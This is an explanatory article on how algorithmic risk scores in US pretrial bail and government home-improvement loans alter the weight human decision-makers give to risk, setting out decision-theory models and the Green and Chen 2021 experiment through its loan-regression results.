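# How risk assessment tools change the weight people give to risk in bail and loan decisions

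## Risk scores and the decisions they inform

A risk assessment tool is a statistical model that predicts the chance of a bad outcome for one person. In American criminal courts, the bad outcome is usually a missed court date or a new arrest before trial. In lending, it is an unpaid loan. The tool shows its prediction as a number or category, called the score, which a judge or loan officer reads alongside the rest of the file before deciding. In an experiment reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021), people who saw a score also changed the weight they gave to risk. This casts doubt on the expectation, held by supporters of these tools, that a score will sharpen an official's estimate of the risk without changing the rest of the decision.

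### From a criminal record to a score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a useful example because its scoring rules are public. The foundation Arnold Ventures created it in 2013 from 1.5 million past cases in nearly 300 jurisdictions, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, an initiative that helps courts adopt the tool. Only about half of those cases were usable. The rest had incomplete records or involved people the court had kept in jail, who had no chance to miss a hearing.

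*How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, lists the nine facts the tool uses: age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was already pending, earlier misdemeanor, felony and violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. The tool does not use race or gender. The points for each fact depend on the outcome being predicted. Four things count toward the score for failure to appear: a pending charge, any prior conviction, and the recent and older missed court dates. The tool converts the total to a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 is the riskiest. It uses seven factors to score the risk of a new arrest on a second 1-to-6 scale, and five to predict a new violent arrest, which it reports as a "violence flag" that is either present or absent.

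A clerk could calculate a PSA score on paper. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in the courts, reports that the PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard technique for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with the results rounded to whole numbers. Most tools now in use rely on similarly old statistical methods, and machine learning is rare. Their accuracy is moderate. One systematic review it cites found that six pretrial tools, including the PSA, scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. If one released defendant went on to miss court and another did not, a tool with a score in this range would rank the first as riskier about two times in three.

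A PSA score expresses only a likelihood. The recommendation comes from a Release Conditions Matrix, a policy that matches scores to conditions of release, which local officials have to write before a court starts using the PSA. Two counties with different matrices can therefore give different recommendations for the same defendant with the same scores. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) studied the tool in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them, and could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

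Such tools are common and still spreading. In *Pretrial Information Briefing*, Petis (2026) counted 24 states whose bail laws include pretrial risk assessment. The PSA alone covers all of Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Implementing the PSA* also lists 148 counties and cities, from Los Angeles County, with ten million people, to Harding County, New Mexico, with 657. Nineteen of those places have a start date of 2025 or 2026. Other jurisdictions have built their own tools or use rival national ones, such as Virginia's VPRAI, Ohio's ORAS-PAT and the commercial product COMPAS, all listed in Mapping Pretrial Injustice's *National Tools*.

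### What a judge decides after an arrest

After an arrest in the United States, the defendant makes a first appearance before a judge, who explains the charges and usually decides what happens until trial. These hearings often take a few minutes. Petis (2024) describes the judge's options in *Navigating Bail Reform in America*. The mildest is release on recognizance, which requires only a promise to return. An unsecured bond adds a sum that the defendant will owe if they fail to appear. A secured bond requires money or property up front. The judge may also attach conditions such as check-ins or travel limits. The most severe option is preventive detention, which means jail until trial with no chance to post bail.

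A judge who sets bail higher than the defendant can pay has in effect detained that person. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2022) cites data showing that more than 60% of inmates held before trial are there because they cannot pay bail.

According to Imai and colleagues, the two main risks at the hearing are that the defendant will not return to court and that the defendant will commit a new crime in the meantime. Arizona and Iowa laws direct judges to consider both risks, while the New York provision that Imai and colleagues cite covers only the risk that the defendant will not return.

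Other considerations favor release. The defendant is legally innocent. In *Stack v. Boyle* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that freedom before conviction "permits the unhampered preparation of a defense" and prevents punishment before conviction. A person in jail has a harder time meeting a lawyer or finding a witness, and the Commission on Civil Rights lists a higher likelihood of conviction among the consequences of detention, along with damage to housing and employment. Green and Chen add longer prison sentences, sexual abuse, and hardship for the defendant's family. The Supreme Court has since said that release is not an absolute right, but the law in many places favors release. California's legislature, for instance, funds a pretrial program whose stated purpose is to help judges "impose the least restrictive conditions to address public safety and return to court" (quoted in Judicial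 Council of California, 2025).

Releasing a defendant can also serve public safety. The Commission also lists increased recidivism among the effects of pretrial detention, so a judge who jails someone to protect the public may reduce the risk for a few weeks but raise it over the following year. Still, at the hearing the judge usually has to weigh the immediate reduction in risk against the harm detention does to the defendant.

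### The same trade in a government loan

When a homeowner applies for a loan to fix a roof or insulate the walls, any lender will want to know how likely the applicant is to default (stop repaying the loan). A commercial bank can decide mostly on that basis, either pricing the loan to reflect the risk or turning the applicant down.

The U.S. government offers home-improvement loans to low-income people who cannot get affordable ones from banks, as Green and Chen explain. Defaults cost public money, so repayment matters, but the program is also meant to promote equity, economic development and stable neighborhoods by lending to people whom a cautious lender would refuse. A loan officer who rejects every applicant with a worrying chance of default protects the budget but defeats much of the program's purpose.

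Private lenders routinely score applicants, but Green and Chen knew of no government that used risk scores to award home-improvement loans. They chose this setting because it resembles other public programs that do use scores to allocate help. Their results are therefore evidence about what might happen if governments adopted such scores, and only indirect evidence about current government practice.

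### Estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it

Judges setting bail and loan officers both estimate how likely a bad outcome is and decide how much of that risk to accept for the sake of other goals. The estimate has a right answer, at least in principle, because one can check it against what later happens, but there is no such check on the decision about how much risk to accept.

Two judges can read the same file, agree that the defendant has a 30% chance of missing court, and still make different decisions. If one detains anyone above 25% and the other detains only people above 40%, the defendant will be jailed by the first and released by the second. Their thresholds differ because they disagree about how bad a missed hearing is compared with weeks in jail for someone who would have turned up. If an accurate score lowered both judges' estimates to 20%, the first judge would also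 release the defendant, which is the kind of improvement that supporters of the tools have in mind. But no score, however accurate, can show whether 25% or 40% is the better threshold. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi likewise argue that choosing the cutoffs that turn a probability into a label such as "high risk" is a normative matter, not an empirical one.

People rarely apply a sharp cutoff. A job, a sick child or a persuasive lawyer may change the decision in either direction. A decision rule describes an official more realistically. It gives the probability that they will detain a defendant or reject a loan applicant at each level of perceived risk, which is the official's own estimate of the chance of a bad outcome. Green and Chen use this description to distinguish two ways in which a rule can become more focused on risk.

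One change is greater risk aversion, which here means that an official is more likely to detain or reject people at every level of perceived risk. (Economists use the term more broadly, for a dislike of gambles.) The first judge above is more risk-averse than the second. The other change is greater risk sensitivity, which means that the likelihood of detention or rejection rises more steeply with perceived risk. The official becomes harsher with people who seem dangerous and more lenient with people who seem safe. The invented figures below show the share of defendants a judge detains under three rules.

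| Perceived risk | Original rule | More risk-averse | More risk-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| 40% | 30% | 45% | 30% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 80% |

The difference between risk aversion and risk sensitivity affects how many people are detained. In a hypothetical county with 80 defendants at 20% risk and 20 at 40%, the original rule detains 14 people, the risk-averse rule 25 and the risk-sensitive rule 10. In a second county, with 20 defendants at 20% risk, 20 at 40% and 60 at 60%, the original rule detains 44, the risk-averse rule 58 and the risk-sensitive rule 55. Risk aversion raises the total whatever the mix of low- and high-risk defendants, while risk sensitivity can raise or lower it depending on the mix.

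Green and Chen point out that past and present discrimination has left Black Americans with higher measured risks of arrest and default than white Americans. Giving more weight to risk can therefore widen the racial gap in detention even while fewer people are detained overall, and someone who looked only at the jail population would count the change as a success.

### What supporters assume and what critics fear

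Policymakers' case for adopting these tools, as Green and Chen summarize it, is that scores improve officials' predictions without changing how officials weigh risk in their decisions, and that better decisions will follow as long as the official keeps the final say. Few supporters explicitly state the assumption about how officials weigh risk, and it is instead implied in the way they talk about information.

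In 2026, for example, Oklahoma passed a law that requires courts to consider validated risk assessments when they set conditions of release, starting on January 1, 2027. Its House sponsor, Erick Harris, said in the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Public Protection Act Signed into Law* (2026) that the law would protect communities by "giving judges better information to make informed decisions." The advocacy group Right on Crime stresses in *Oklahoma Advances Risk-Based Pretrial Decisions with Senate Bill 1618* that judges keep full discretion. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research says the same about the PSA.

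Harris expects the information to stop "dangerous criminals from slipping through the cracks." Reformers elsewhere have adopted the same kind of tool hoping to release more people and reduce racial bias. Both hopes can be reasonable if judges keep the same decision rule. An accurate score will lead them to release more people where they have been overestimating risk and detain more where they have been underestimating it. If the score also changes the rule, neither side can predict the result from the tool's accuracy.

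Scholars and activists have worried that a risk score will lead judges to give more weight to the harm it measures and neglect others. The score puts a number on one possible harm, such as a missed hearing, but not on the harms of detention, such as a lost job or a child without a parent at home.

In the best-known protest, more than 100 organizations signed a joint statement in 2018 opposing risk assessment as the replacement for money bail. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' announcement, *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*, urged jurisdictions to keep the tools out of pretrial decisions, end money bail and severely restrict detention. The signers included the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund. Green and Chen read the statement as a warning that an emphasis on risk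 will lead judges to treat defendants more harshly.

Much of the announcement instead concerns the quality of the estimates, particularly the claim that biased policing makes Black and Latino defendants look riskier in the data than they are. The Brooklyn Community Bail Fund, a charity that paid bail for people who could not afford it, reported that New York City's tool had rated 88% of its clients as moderate to high risk and not recommended them for release, yet 95% of its clients made every court date. Those clients were not a random sample of defendants, since their bail was modest and they had a charity's support. But the example shows that "moderate risk" may describe someone who will very probably turn up, and a judge who sees only the label may not realize it.

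The PSA's funder, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018), now Arnold Ventures, replied that it shared the coalition's goals of limiting detention and reducing racial bias, and that the tools had a valuable role in reaching them. Better data and more openness about how a tool works would partly address the complaint about biased estimates, but not the other complaint, because even a perfectly accurate score could lead a judge to give risk more weight than before.

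## How a score could change the decision rule

The two judges who disagreed about a 30% risk had thresholds of 25% and 40%. A short formula links such thresholds to how bad a judge considers each possible mistake. Write c_I for the cost of detaining someone harmless, and c_II for the cost of releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime. If the chance of a bad outcome is p, detention has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_I and release has an expected cost of p × c_II. The two are equal at the threshold

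p* = c_I / (c_I + c_II)

A judge who wants to minimize the expected cost detains people above this threshold and releases everyone else. A judge with a threshold of 25% considers a wrongful release three times as bad as a wrongful detention, and one with a threshold of 40% considers it 1.5 times as bad. For a loan officer, c_I is the cost of turning away someone who would have repaid, and c_II is the cost of lending to someone who defaults.

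The formula is simplified and leaves out, for instance, the harm of detaining someone who would have offended, although that person can also lose a job or a home. But it shows why supporters expect a score not to change the threshold. The threshold depends only on how bad each of the two mistakes is, so a better estimate of p does not change it. A score can change the threshold only by changing how bad one of the mistakes is, or seems, to the person deciding.

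### The cost of going against advice

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, built a mathematical model of one way this could happen. They suppose that officials bear an extra penalty when they go against a tool's recommendation and turn out to be wrong. If the tool recommends detention and the judge releases someone who then offends, the judge bears c_II plus D_II. If the tool recommends release and the judge detains someone harmless, the judge bears c_I plus D_I. A judge who follows the recommendation and turns out to be wrong bears only c_I or c_II, depending on the error. The extra penalty falls only on the official, since a crime does the public the same harm whatever the tool recommended.

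The judge now has two thresholds:

After a recommendation to detain: c_I / (c_I + c_II + D_II)

After a recommendation to release: (c_I + D_I) / (c_I + c_II + D_I)

If both ordinary costs and both extra costs equal 1, the threshold for detention is 1/2 without a recommendation, 1/3 after a recommendation to detain and 2/3 after a recommendation to release. Now suppose a judge has read the file, heard the defendant and taken the tool's advice into account, and estimates the risk at 40%. The judge will release the defendant if the tool recommended release, but detain the defendant if it recommended detention. The 40% estimate already reflects any information in the recommendation, so the difference comes entirely from the extra costs.

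McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as the extra costs grow, officials follow recommendations more often and their decisions get worse from the public's point of view. Officials make less use of what only they know, such as how a defendant answered questions in court. If the extra costs are high enough, a recommendation can do more harm than having no tool. The effect is strongest in uncertain cases, because an official who is sure of the outcome isn't worried about making a mistake. The PSA is moderately accurate, so many cases will still be uncertain after the judge has seen the score.

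### From two thresholds to a steeper rule

The model tends to produce greater risk sensitivity. An example with three invented judges who rank the two mistakes differently shows how. Both extra costs are again 1.

| Judge's ordinary costs | Threshold without a tool | After "release" | After "detain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful release three times as bad (c_I = 1, c_II = 3) | 25% | 40% | 20% |
| Both mistakes equally bad (1 and 1) | 50% | 67% | 33% |
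| Wrongful detention three times as bad (3 and 1) | 75% | 80% | 60% |

Without a tool, one of the three judges would detain a defendant with a 30% risk, and two would detain a defendant with a 70% risk. If the tool recommends release for the 30% defendant and detention for the 70% defendant, none of the judges would detain the 30% defendant and all three would detain the 70% defendant. The recommendations make detention rarer at low risk and more common at high risk.

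This result depends on the judges' own estimates mostly agreeing with the tool. Where they disagree, the effect reverses. The judge with the 50% threshold will now detain some people whose risk they estimate at 40%, because the tool recommended detention, and release some they estimate at 60%, because it recommended release. With many such cases, decisions would follow the judges' own estimates less closely than before.

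Uniform risk aversion is harder to explain. The extra penalty would have to apply only to the mistake of releasing or lending, which means setting D_I to zero. The threshold would then still fall from 1/2 to 1/3 after a recommendation to detain, but it would stay at 1/2 after a recommendation to release, so low-risk people would fare no worse than before. The penalty would therefore also have to apply when the tool rates someone as fairly safe.

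### Blame and loss aversion

McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why a bad outcome might be worse for officials who ignored a tool's warning. One is that they may face more blame. A bad outcome can lead to an audit, a lawsuit or a public outcry, and the decision is harder to defend if a tool had warned against it. People who formally review judges are supposed to consider the judge's reasoning and ignore the outcome of the case. But they know the outcome, and it may affect their view of a judge who ignored a warning.

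*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2025) collects some anecdotes about decisions that go against a tool. Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for removal over the low bail set for a person who later committed a lethal crime, and critics complained in part that the bail did not fit the risk assessment. A school therapist described the awkwardness of having a tool rate someone as high risk when "you're just going to let them go." These anecdotes show that some people expect blame for going against a tool, but not how often that expectation changes a decision.

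Blame of this kind is likely to give officials a reason to be harsher after a warning but little reason to be more lenient after a low score. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so a judge who wrongly detains someone may never face scrutiny. The same is true of a manager who turns down a good job applicant.

In Albright's model, a mistake hurts a judge less if the judge followed a recommendation, because the judge can point to whoever wrote it. Judges in New York City, for example, have said in court that they released people only "because the law forced them to." Suppose that a recommendation to release cuts the penalty for a wrongful release from 1 to 1/2. The threshold then rises from 1/2 to 2/3, making the judge more lenient, just as it did with McLaughlin and Spiess's extra penalty of 1. The model fits Albright's finding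 that recommending lenient bail in Kentucky made such bail 30–40% more common in marginal cases.

But agreeing with a tool may not always protect an official. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal court judges, notes that scores can misrepresent risks in ways that undermine the legitimacy of the people who use the scores. A judge who expects the public to distrust the tool has less to gain from following it.

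The other reason is loss aversion, which could operate even if nobody reviewed the decision. In prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk, people judge an outcome against a reference point, and a loss relative to that point hurts more than an equal gain pleases. McLaughlin and Spiess take the reference point to be the result of following the recommendation. Suppose the tool recommends detention and the judge releases the defendant anyway. If the defendant offends, the judge has done worse than by following the tool, and gives that loss a weight of λ, a number greater than 1. If the defendant causes no trouble, the judge has done better than by following the tool, but gives that gain a weight of only 1.

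The extra costs are then (λ − 1) × c_I and (λ − 1) × c_II. If λ is 2 and both ordinary costs are 1, both extra costs are 1, as in the first example. Loss aversion multiplies the cost of both mistakes by the same factor, λ. When λ is 2, a judge's threshold, expressed as odds, halves after a recommendation to detain and doubles after a recommendation to release. Loss aversion is therefore a natural explanation for greater risk sensitivity, but it explains uniform risk aversion poorly unless people take almost every score as a warning.

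### Scores that work as advice

Many tools show a score without recommending anything, and Green and Chen tested scores of this kind. A reader can still infer advice from the score. A doctor may take a high predicted risk of a disease as a recommendation to test, and a judge may take "high risk" as a recommendation to detain. In the simplest version of this idea, McLaughlin and Spiess assume that officials treat any score above their ordinary threshold as advice to avoid the risk and any score below it as advice to take the risk. The two thresholds then work as before.

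In another version, the extra cost varies with the score. Releasing someone who then offends adds a cost of D_II multiplied by the predicted risk, so this error is worse after a score of 90% than after one of 60%. Detaining someone harmless adds a cost of D_I multiplied by the predicted chance of a good outcome. With all four costs at 1, the threshold falls from 2/3 at a score of zero to 1/3 at a score of 100%, which again makes officials more risk-sensitive.

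This second version can also produce uniform risk aversion, although McLaughlin and Spiess do not work out that case. If D_I is zero, so that nobody is blamed for caution, and the other costs stay at 1, the threshold is below its no-score level of 50% at every score above zero. It is 48% at a score of 10%, 43% at 30% and 37% at 70%. A loan officer might reason that if a loan with a predicted 10% risk goes bad, they will have to explain why they approved it despite the score, but that they will not have to explain a rejection. Whether officials respond to scores by such small degrees is an empirical question that the formula does not settle.

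If scores distort decisions in these ways, hiding some of them could help. McLaughlin and Spiess propose withholding scores close to the borderline, which give little information about which decision is right but can still influence the official's decision.

They illustrate this with an example in which the tool and the judge each have a separate clue about the defendant, a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The true risk is the average of the two clues. Wrongful release and wrongful detention each carry a loss of 1, so the judge should release the defendant if the average is 1/2 or less. Suppose the tool's clue is 0.55. The judge should then release the defendant if the judge's own clue is 0.45 or less. But if a wrongful release against the tool's implied advice carries an extra loss of 1, the judge releases only when the average is 1/3 or less, which requires a clue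 below about 0.12. The judge therefore wrongly detains defendants whose clues fall between 0.12 and 0.45, a third of all defendants with that score. If the judge doesn't see the score, the judge assumes the tool's clue is 0.5 and releases everyone whose other clue is 0.5 or less, which is wrong only for the 5% of these defendants between 0.45 and 0.5.

For tools that give recommendations, their equivalent is a "don't know" answer. They also suggest that a tool should recommend detention less often if officials are too reluctant to overrule it. They show that with a well-chosen "don't know" range, the official and the tool together can do at least as well as either alone, as long as a "don't know" answer has no extra downside of its own.

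These proposals rest on the demanding assumptions that officials understand a missing score means a middling one and that they agree with the tool's designer about how bad each mistake is. If a judge's threshold was already wrong by the designer's standards, extra pressure to follow the tool could improve decisions. A court might also struggle to reconcile missing scores with a law like Kentucky's 2011 statute, which, as Albright explains, required judges to consider the predicted risk.

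### Losses, reminders of risk and numbers

The remaining explanations don't depend on a recommendation or on anyone assigning blame. Green and Chen explain that scholars who worry that scores make risk more prominent draw on research about framing, the effect of describing the same choice in different terms. People try harder to avoid an outcome when it is described as a loss, and a score for "failure to appear" describes a bail decision in terms of one possible loss. If this makes a wrongful release seem twice as bad, c_II goes from 1 to 2 and the threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/3 whatever the score is, so this explanation predicts uniform risk aversion.

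Framing can influence judges. *Gains, Losses, and Judges* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2018) reports eight studies with more than a thousand judges, who decided cases differently depending on whether the facts involved gains or losses. People who face a certain loss often gamble to avoid it, and judges in the studies did too. Weeks in jail are a certain loss for the defendant, while release is a gamble, so a judge who thought of the jail time as a loss might lean toward release. Framing leads to caution only if the score draws attention to the missed hearing or the new crime and away from the harm of detention.

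Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues (2023) tested framing more directly in *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias*. They gave 246 people who work in pretrial courts written cases that presented the risk as either a chance of success or a chance of failure. They found that the wording made no difference to the release recommendations. This is evidence against the idea that negative wording causes the harm. It is weaker evidence about the effect of adding a score, because the study compared different ways of presenting a score.

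The way a risk estimate is presented can affect psychiatric decisions, though the effect seems to depend on who reads it. Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues, in *Communicating violence risk*, describe an earlier experiment in which clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in the hospital if they read that "20 out of 100 patients" like this one would be violent than if they read "20% likely." The figures are equivalent, but patients may be easier to picture than a percentage. In a follow-up, Monahan and colleagues found that the "20 out of 100" format and a vivid description of the violence each made clinicians more cautious, but only those who worked in forensic facilities. Zottola and colleagues compared the same two formats among court staff and found no overall difference.

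Priming is a simpler mechanism. A reminder of risk makes people act more cautiously, even if nothing about their options has changed. Green and Chen cite studies in which such reminders made people less willing to take or support risky decisions. Financial professionals reacted this way too, despite their experience. If priming is the cause, the number itself should hardly matter, and a line on the form asking for the judge's own estimate of the risk might have much the same effect as a score.

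The prediction is again uniform risk aversion, but a reminder should have little effect on people who are already thinking about risk. Green and Chen hypothesize that a score may strengthen an existing focus on risk in some settings and introduce a new concern in others. Bail judges already know that defendants may flee, but someone awarding loans meant to help poor homeowners may have been thinking less about risk.

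The last explanation is that a score puts a number on the risk but not on the harm of detention. Experiments on numerical trade-offs have found that people favor the option that does better on whatever is expressed as a number. If people compare the score with a typical one, a low score can then help a defendant as much as a high one hurts, which would make decisions more risk-sensitive. Someone who compares it with zero will count even 10% against the defendant and become more risk-averse instead.

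The table shows how each account predicts negative decisions will change when officials see a score, with perceived risk held constant. Several accounts predict the same pattern, so the observed pattern can rule out some accounts but cannot identify the cause by itself.

| Account | Low-risk cases | High-risk cases |
|---|---|---|
| The score only improves the estimate | No change | No change |
| Loss aversion around the tool's advice | Fewer | More |
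| Blame for ignoring a warning, with a fixed cutoff | No change | More |
| Blame that grows with the score | Slightly more | More |
| Protection from blame for following lenient advice | Fewer | No change |
| Framing around the loss the score measures | More | More |
| Priming people to think of risk | More | More |
| Pull of the number, compared with a typical score | Fewer | More |
| Pull of the number, compared with zero | More | More |

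## The bail and loan experiment of 2021

These predictions are hard to test because they all concern people with the same perceived risk. A court that adopts a risk assessment tool can count how many defendants its judges detain before and after. If the number falls, the judges may have come to see defendants as safer, or they may have become more willing to release people they see as dangerous. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how risky the judge thought each defendant was, which courts do not record.

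Green and Chen designed their 2021 study around this problem. They already knew from an earlier experiment that scores change people's estimates. In March 2019, they had asked almost 1,900 people to predict whether defendants would violate the terms of their release or borrowers would default, and most ways of presenting a score made the predictions more accurate (*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*). But nobody in that experiment had to decide whether to detain a defendant or reject a loan, so it didn't show how a score affects those decisions.

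For the 2021 experiment, the researchers hypothesized that a score would change both how people estimated risk and how they weighed it in their decisions, making them more attentive to avoiding risk. They also expected the change in weighing to widen racial disparities.

### The participants and the cases

Over two weeks in May 2020, Green and Chen recruited 2,685 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They kept the 2,140 who finished, passed two attention checks and answered a set of comprehension questions correctly within four attempts. Of these, 1,040 worked on bail cases and 1,100 on loans. About 60% were men, 72% were white and 82% had a college degree.

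The participants were laypeople, and Green and Chen say that the results do not directly show how judges or loan officers behave. They defend using laypeople partly by citing research in which judges and financial professionals had many of the same biases as everyone else. They also argue that researchers can run an experiment like this before a court adopts a tool, and so before any real defendant is jailed because of it. That is a good reason to treat the findings as a warning, though any effect in a courtroom could be quite different in size.

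Green and Chen took the bail cases from U.S. Department of Justice data on felony cases filed between 1990 and 2009 in 40 of the country's most populous counties. They kept 47,141 adult defendants, all Black or white, whom the courts had released. About 30% missed court, were arrested again before trial, or both. The loan cases came from 45,218 home-improvement loans from Lending Club, a company that connected borrowers with individual lenders. About 17% of the borrowers defaulted.

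Participants saw cases from a sample of 300 defendants or 300 loans. The bail sample was somewhat riskier than the full set, with a violation rate of 36%. To protect privacy, Green and Chen could include only defendants whose profiles were identical to those of at least two others in the data, so they could not draw a simple random sample. The loan sample was random, and 15% of its borrowers defaulted. These borrowers only loosely represent the low-income homeowners whom the government program in the scenario would serve, because they earned about $93,000 a year on average and had all already obtained a loan from the private market.

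### How good the scores were

Green and Chen built their own tools with gradient boosted trees, a machine learning method that combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. The bail model used five facts about a defendant: age, type of offense, number of prior arrests, number of prior convictions, and whether the person had ever missed court. Participants also saw the defendant's race and gender, which the model did not use. The loan model used the applicant's income, credit score category and home ownership, along with the loan's size, interest rate, monthly payment and length.

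The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), on which existing pretrial tools score between 0.64 and 0.73. For every possible "high risk" cutoff, the curve plots the share of violators above the cutoff against the share of non-violators above it. The area under the curve is the chance that the model gives a random violator a higher risk score than a random non-violator.

The bail model had an AUC of 0.67 and the loan model 0.69. *Examining Trajectories of Change on the Dynamic Risk Assessment for Offender Re-Entry*, a study of a tool for people under supervision, classes an AUC of 0.64 as good and 0.71 as excellent. The models therefore performed about as well as the tools courts use.

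AUC only measures ranking. If a model halved all its predictions, its AUC would stay the same, but the percentages people saw would be badly wrong. An experiment that shows people percentages therefore also depends on calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match what actually happens. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report it. In their 2019 experiment, Green and Chen used a bail model built from the same records and the same five facts, and found it well calibrated.

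### Why one group predicted and another decided

In each setting, Green and Chen randomly chose half the participants to see the model's score, as a percentage rounded to the nearest ten. Within each half, they randomly assigned three-quarters of the participants to make decisions and one-quarter to make predictions. Participants making decisions read 30 short profiles and chose whether to release or detain each defendant, or whether to approve or reject each loan. Those making predictions read 40 profiles and estimated the risk of each from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten.

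Everyone began with a tutorial on risk and the other considerations that matter in bail and loan decisions. People in the score groups also learned what data the model had used, how accurate it was, and that they could use the score however they liked.

Green and Chen used the predictors' answers to work out what the deciders probably thought the risk was. Asking each person for both an estimate and a decision would have been simpler, but the request for an estimate would have reminded all the deciders of risk, including those who had no score. That could have hidden the effect Green and Chen were looking for.

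Suppose predictors without a score put a defendant's risk at 45% on average, and predictors with a score put it at 35%. Green and Chen would then assign a perceived risk of 45% to every decision about this defendant made without a score, and 35% to every decision made with one. Each average came from about 18 predictors. Predictions about the same person varied widely, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, so a typical average had a standard error of about 5 points. The method cannot show what any particular decider believed. It relies on deciders and predictors reading the same profiles in roughly the same way, and Green and Chen call it a reasonable proxy.

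All participants received $3, and predictors could earn up to $1 more for accuracy. The bonus depended on a version of the Brier score, which Green and Chen had also used in 2019:

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it did not. If a borrower repays, a prediction of 0% scores 1, 50% scores 0.75 and 100% scores 0. People get the highest expected score by reporting the risk they believe. Someone who believes the risk is 30% can expect a score of 0.79 by saying so, compared with 0.75 for saying 50% and 0.70 for saying 0%. Deciders did not receive this bonus.

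### Lower estimates without fewer rejections

The table shows the averages for each group, along with how often the bad outcome really occurred among the 300 people in each sample.

| | Bail, no score | Bail, with score | Loans, no score | Loans, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average perceived risk | 40.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Actual rate of bad outcomes | 36.0% | 36.0% | 15.3% | 15.3% |
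| Quality of predictions (Brier) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Detained or rejected | 44.5% | 42.1% | 22.1% | 23.1% |

In the loan setting, participants without a score thought default was two and a half times as likely as it was. The score corrected much of this error, lowering the perceived risk for 92% of the applicants. If participants had kept the same decision rule, rejections should have fallen sharply. Instead, the rejection rate rose from 22.1% to 23.1%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

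The predictions were better with a score but still not good. A participant who answered 20% for every loan would have scored about 0.87, beating the average participant in both groups.

Green and Chen also compared the changes for each applicant. Among the applicants whose perceived risk fell when participants saw the score, only 52% faced a lower rejection rate. As expected, larger falls in perceived risk went with smaller increases or larger falls in the rejection rate. But on the line that best fits the 300 applicants, a 10-point fall in perceived risk went with a 2.8-point rise in the rejection rate. The line has a slope of 0.42, which implies that an applicant whose perceived risk did not change would have faced a rejection rate about 7 points higher.

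The average results for bail are much closer to what supporters of the tools expect. Perceived risk and detention both fell slightly. The score also changed which facts participants relied on. A past failure to appear added 28 points to a defendant's perceived risk without the score and 20 points with it. But here too, decisions did not always follow estimates. Perceived risk fell for 54% of defendants, and the detention rate fell for only 59% of that group. Something besides the estimates had changed, and identifying it required comparing decisions at the same level of perceived risk.

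### The regression

Green and Chen did this with a logistic regression, which relates the odds of a decision to the things that might influence it. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 75% chance of detention means odds of 3. Write P for the probability of a negative decision, R for perceived risk in units of ten points, and S for whether the participant saw a score (1 if so, 0 if not). The model is:

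ln(P / (1 − P)) = b0 + b1 × R + b2 × S + b3 × R × S + adjustments

The adjustments account for differences in how harsh participants are, for cases that attract harsher decisions than their perceived risk would suggest, and for any change in participants as they work through their 30 cases. Without them, the regression would treat 30 decisions by one strict person as 30 independent pieces of evidence.

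Without a score, b0 is how harsh participants are at zero risk, and b1 is how steeply harshness rises with risk. The coefficients b2 and b3 describe how the score changes this decision rule. R already includes any effect of the score on people's risk estimates, so b2 and b3 would both be zero if the score had no other effect. A positive b2 with b3 near zero would mean greater risk aversion, while a positive b3 would mean greater risk sensitivity.

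| Coefficient | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| b0: starting level without a score | −2.74 | −4.15 |
| b1: effect of each ten points of risk | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| b2: change in the level with a score | −1.14 | +0.74 |
| b3: change in the effect of risk with a score | +0.27 | +0.05 |

Every coefficient except the last differs clearly from zero. Green and Chen estimated the model with Bayesian methods and report that non-Bayesian methods gave almost identical results.

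Without a score, participants were far more tolerant of a given risk in loans than in bail, but b1 was the same in both settings. Ten more points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of a negative decision by 1.82. This is somewhat at odds with Green and Chen's suggestion that people already focus on risk in bail decisions and do so less in loan decisions.

### Loans: more rejections at every level of risk

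For loans, b2 is 0.74, which multiplies the odds of rejection by 2.09 at zero perceived risk. For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30% (R = 3), the log-odds without a score are −4.15 + 0.60 × 3 = −2.35, which corresponds to a rejection probability of 8.7%. With a score, they are −4.15 + 0.74 + 0.65 × 3 = −1.46, or 18.8%. The small positive b3 raises the odds multiplier to about 2.4 at 30% risk, but b3 is too close to zero to show that the rule became steeper. Participants became harsher across the whole range of perceived risk, which is risk aversion in the sense used here.

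Under the same formula, a large fall in perceived risk could leave rejections almost unchanged. Without a score, the average perceived risk is 38.5%, and an applicant at that level has a 13.7% chance of rejection. If the score lowers the perceived risk to 24.3%, the chance of rejection is 6.3% under the old rule and 13.8% under the new one.

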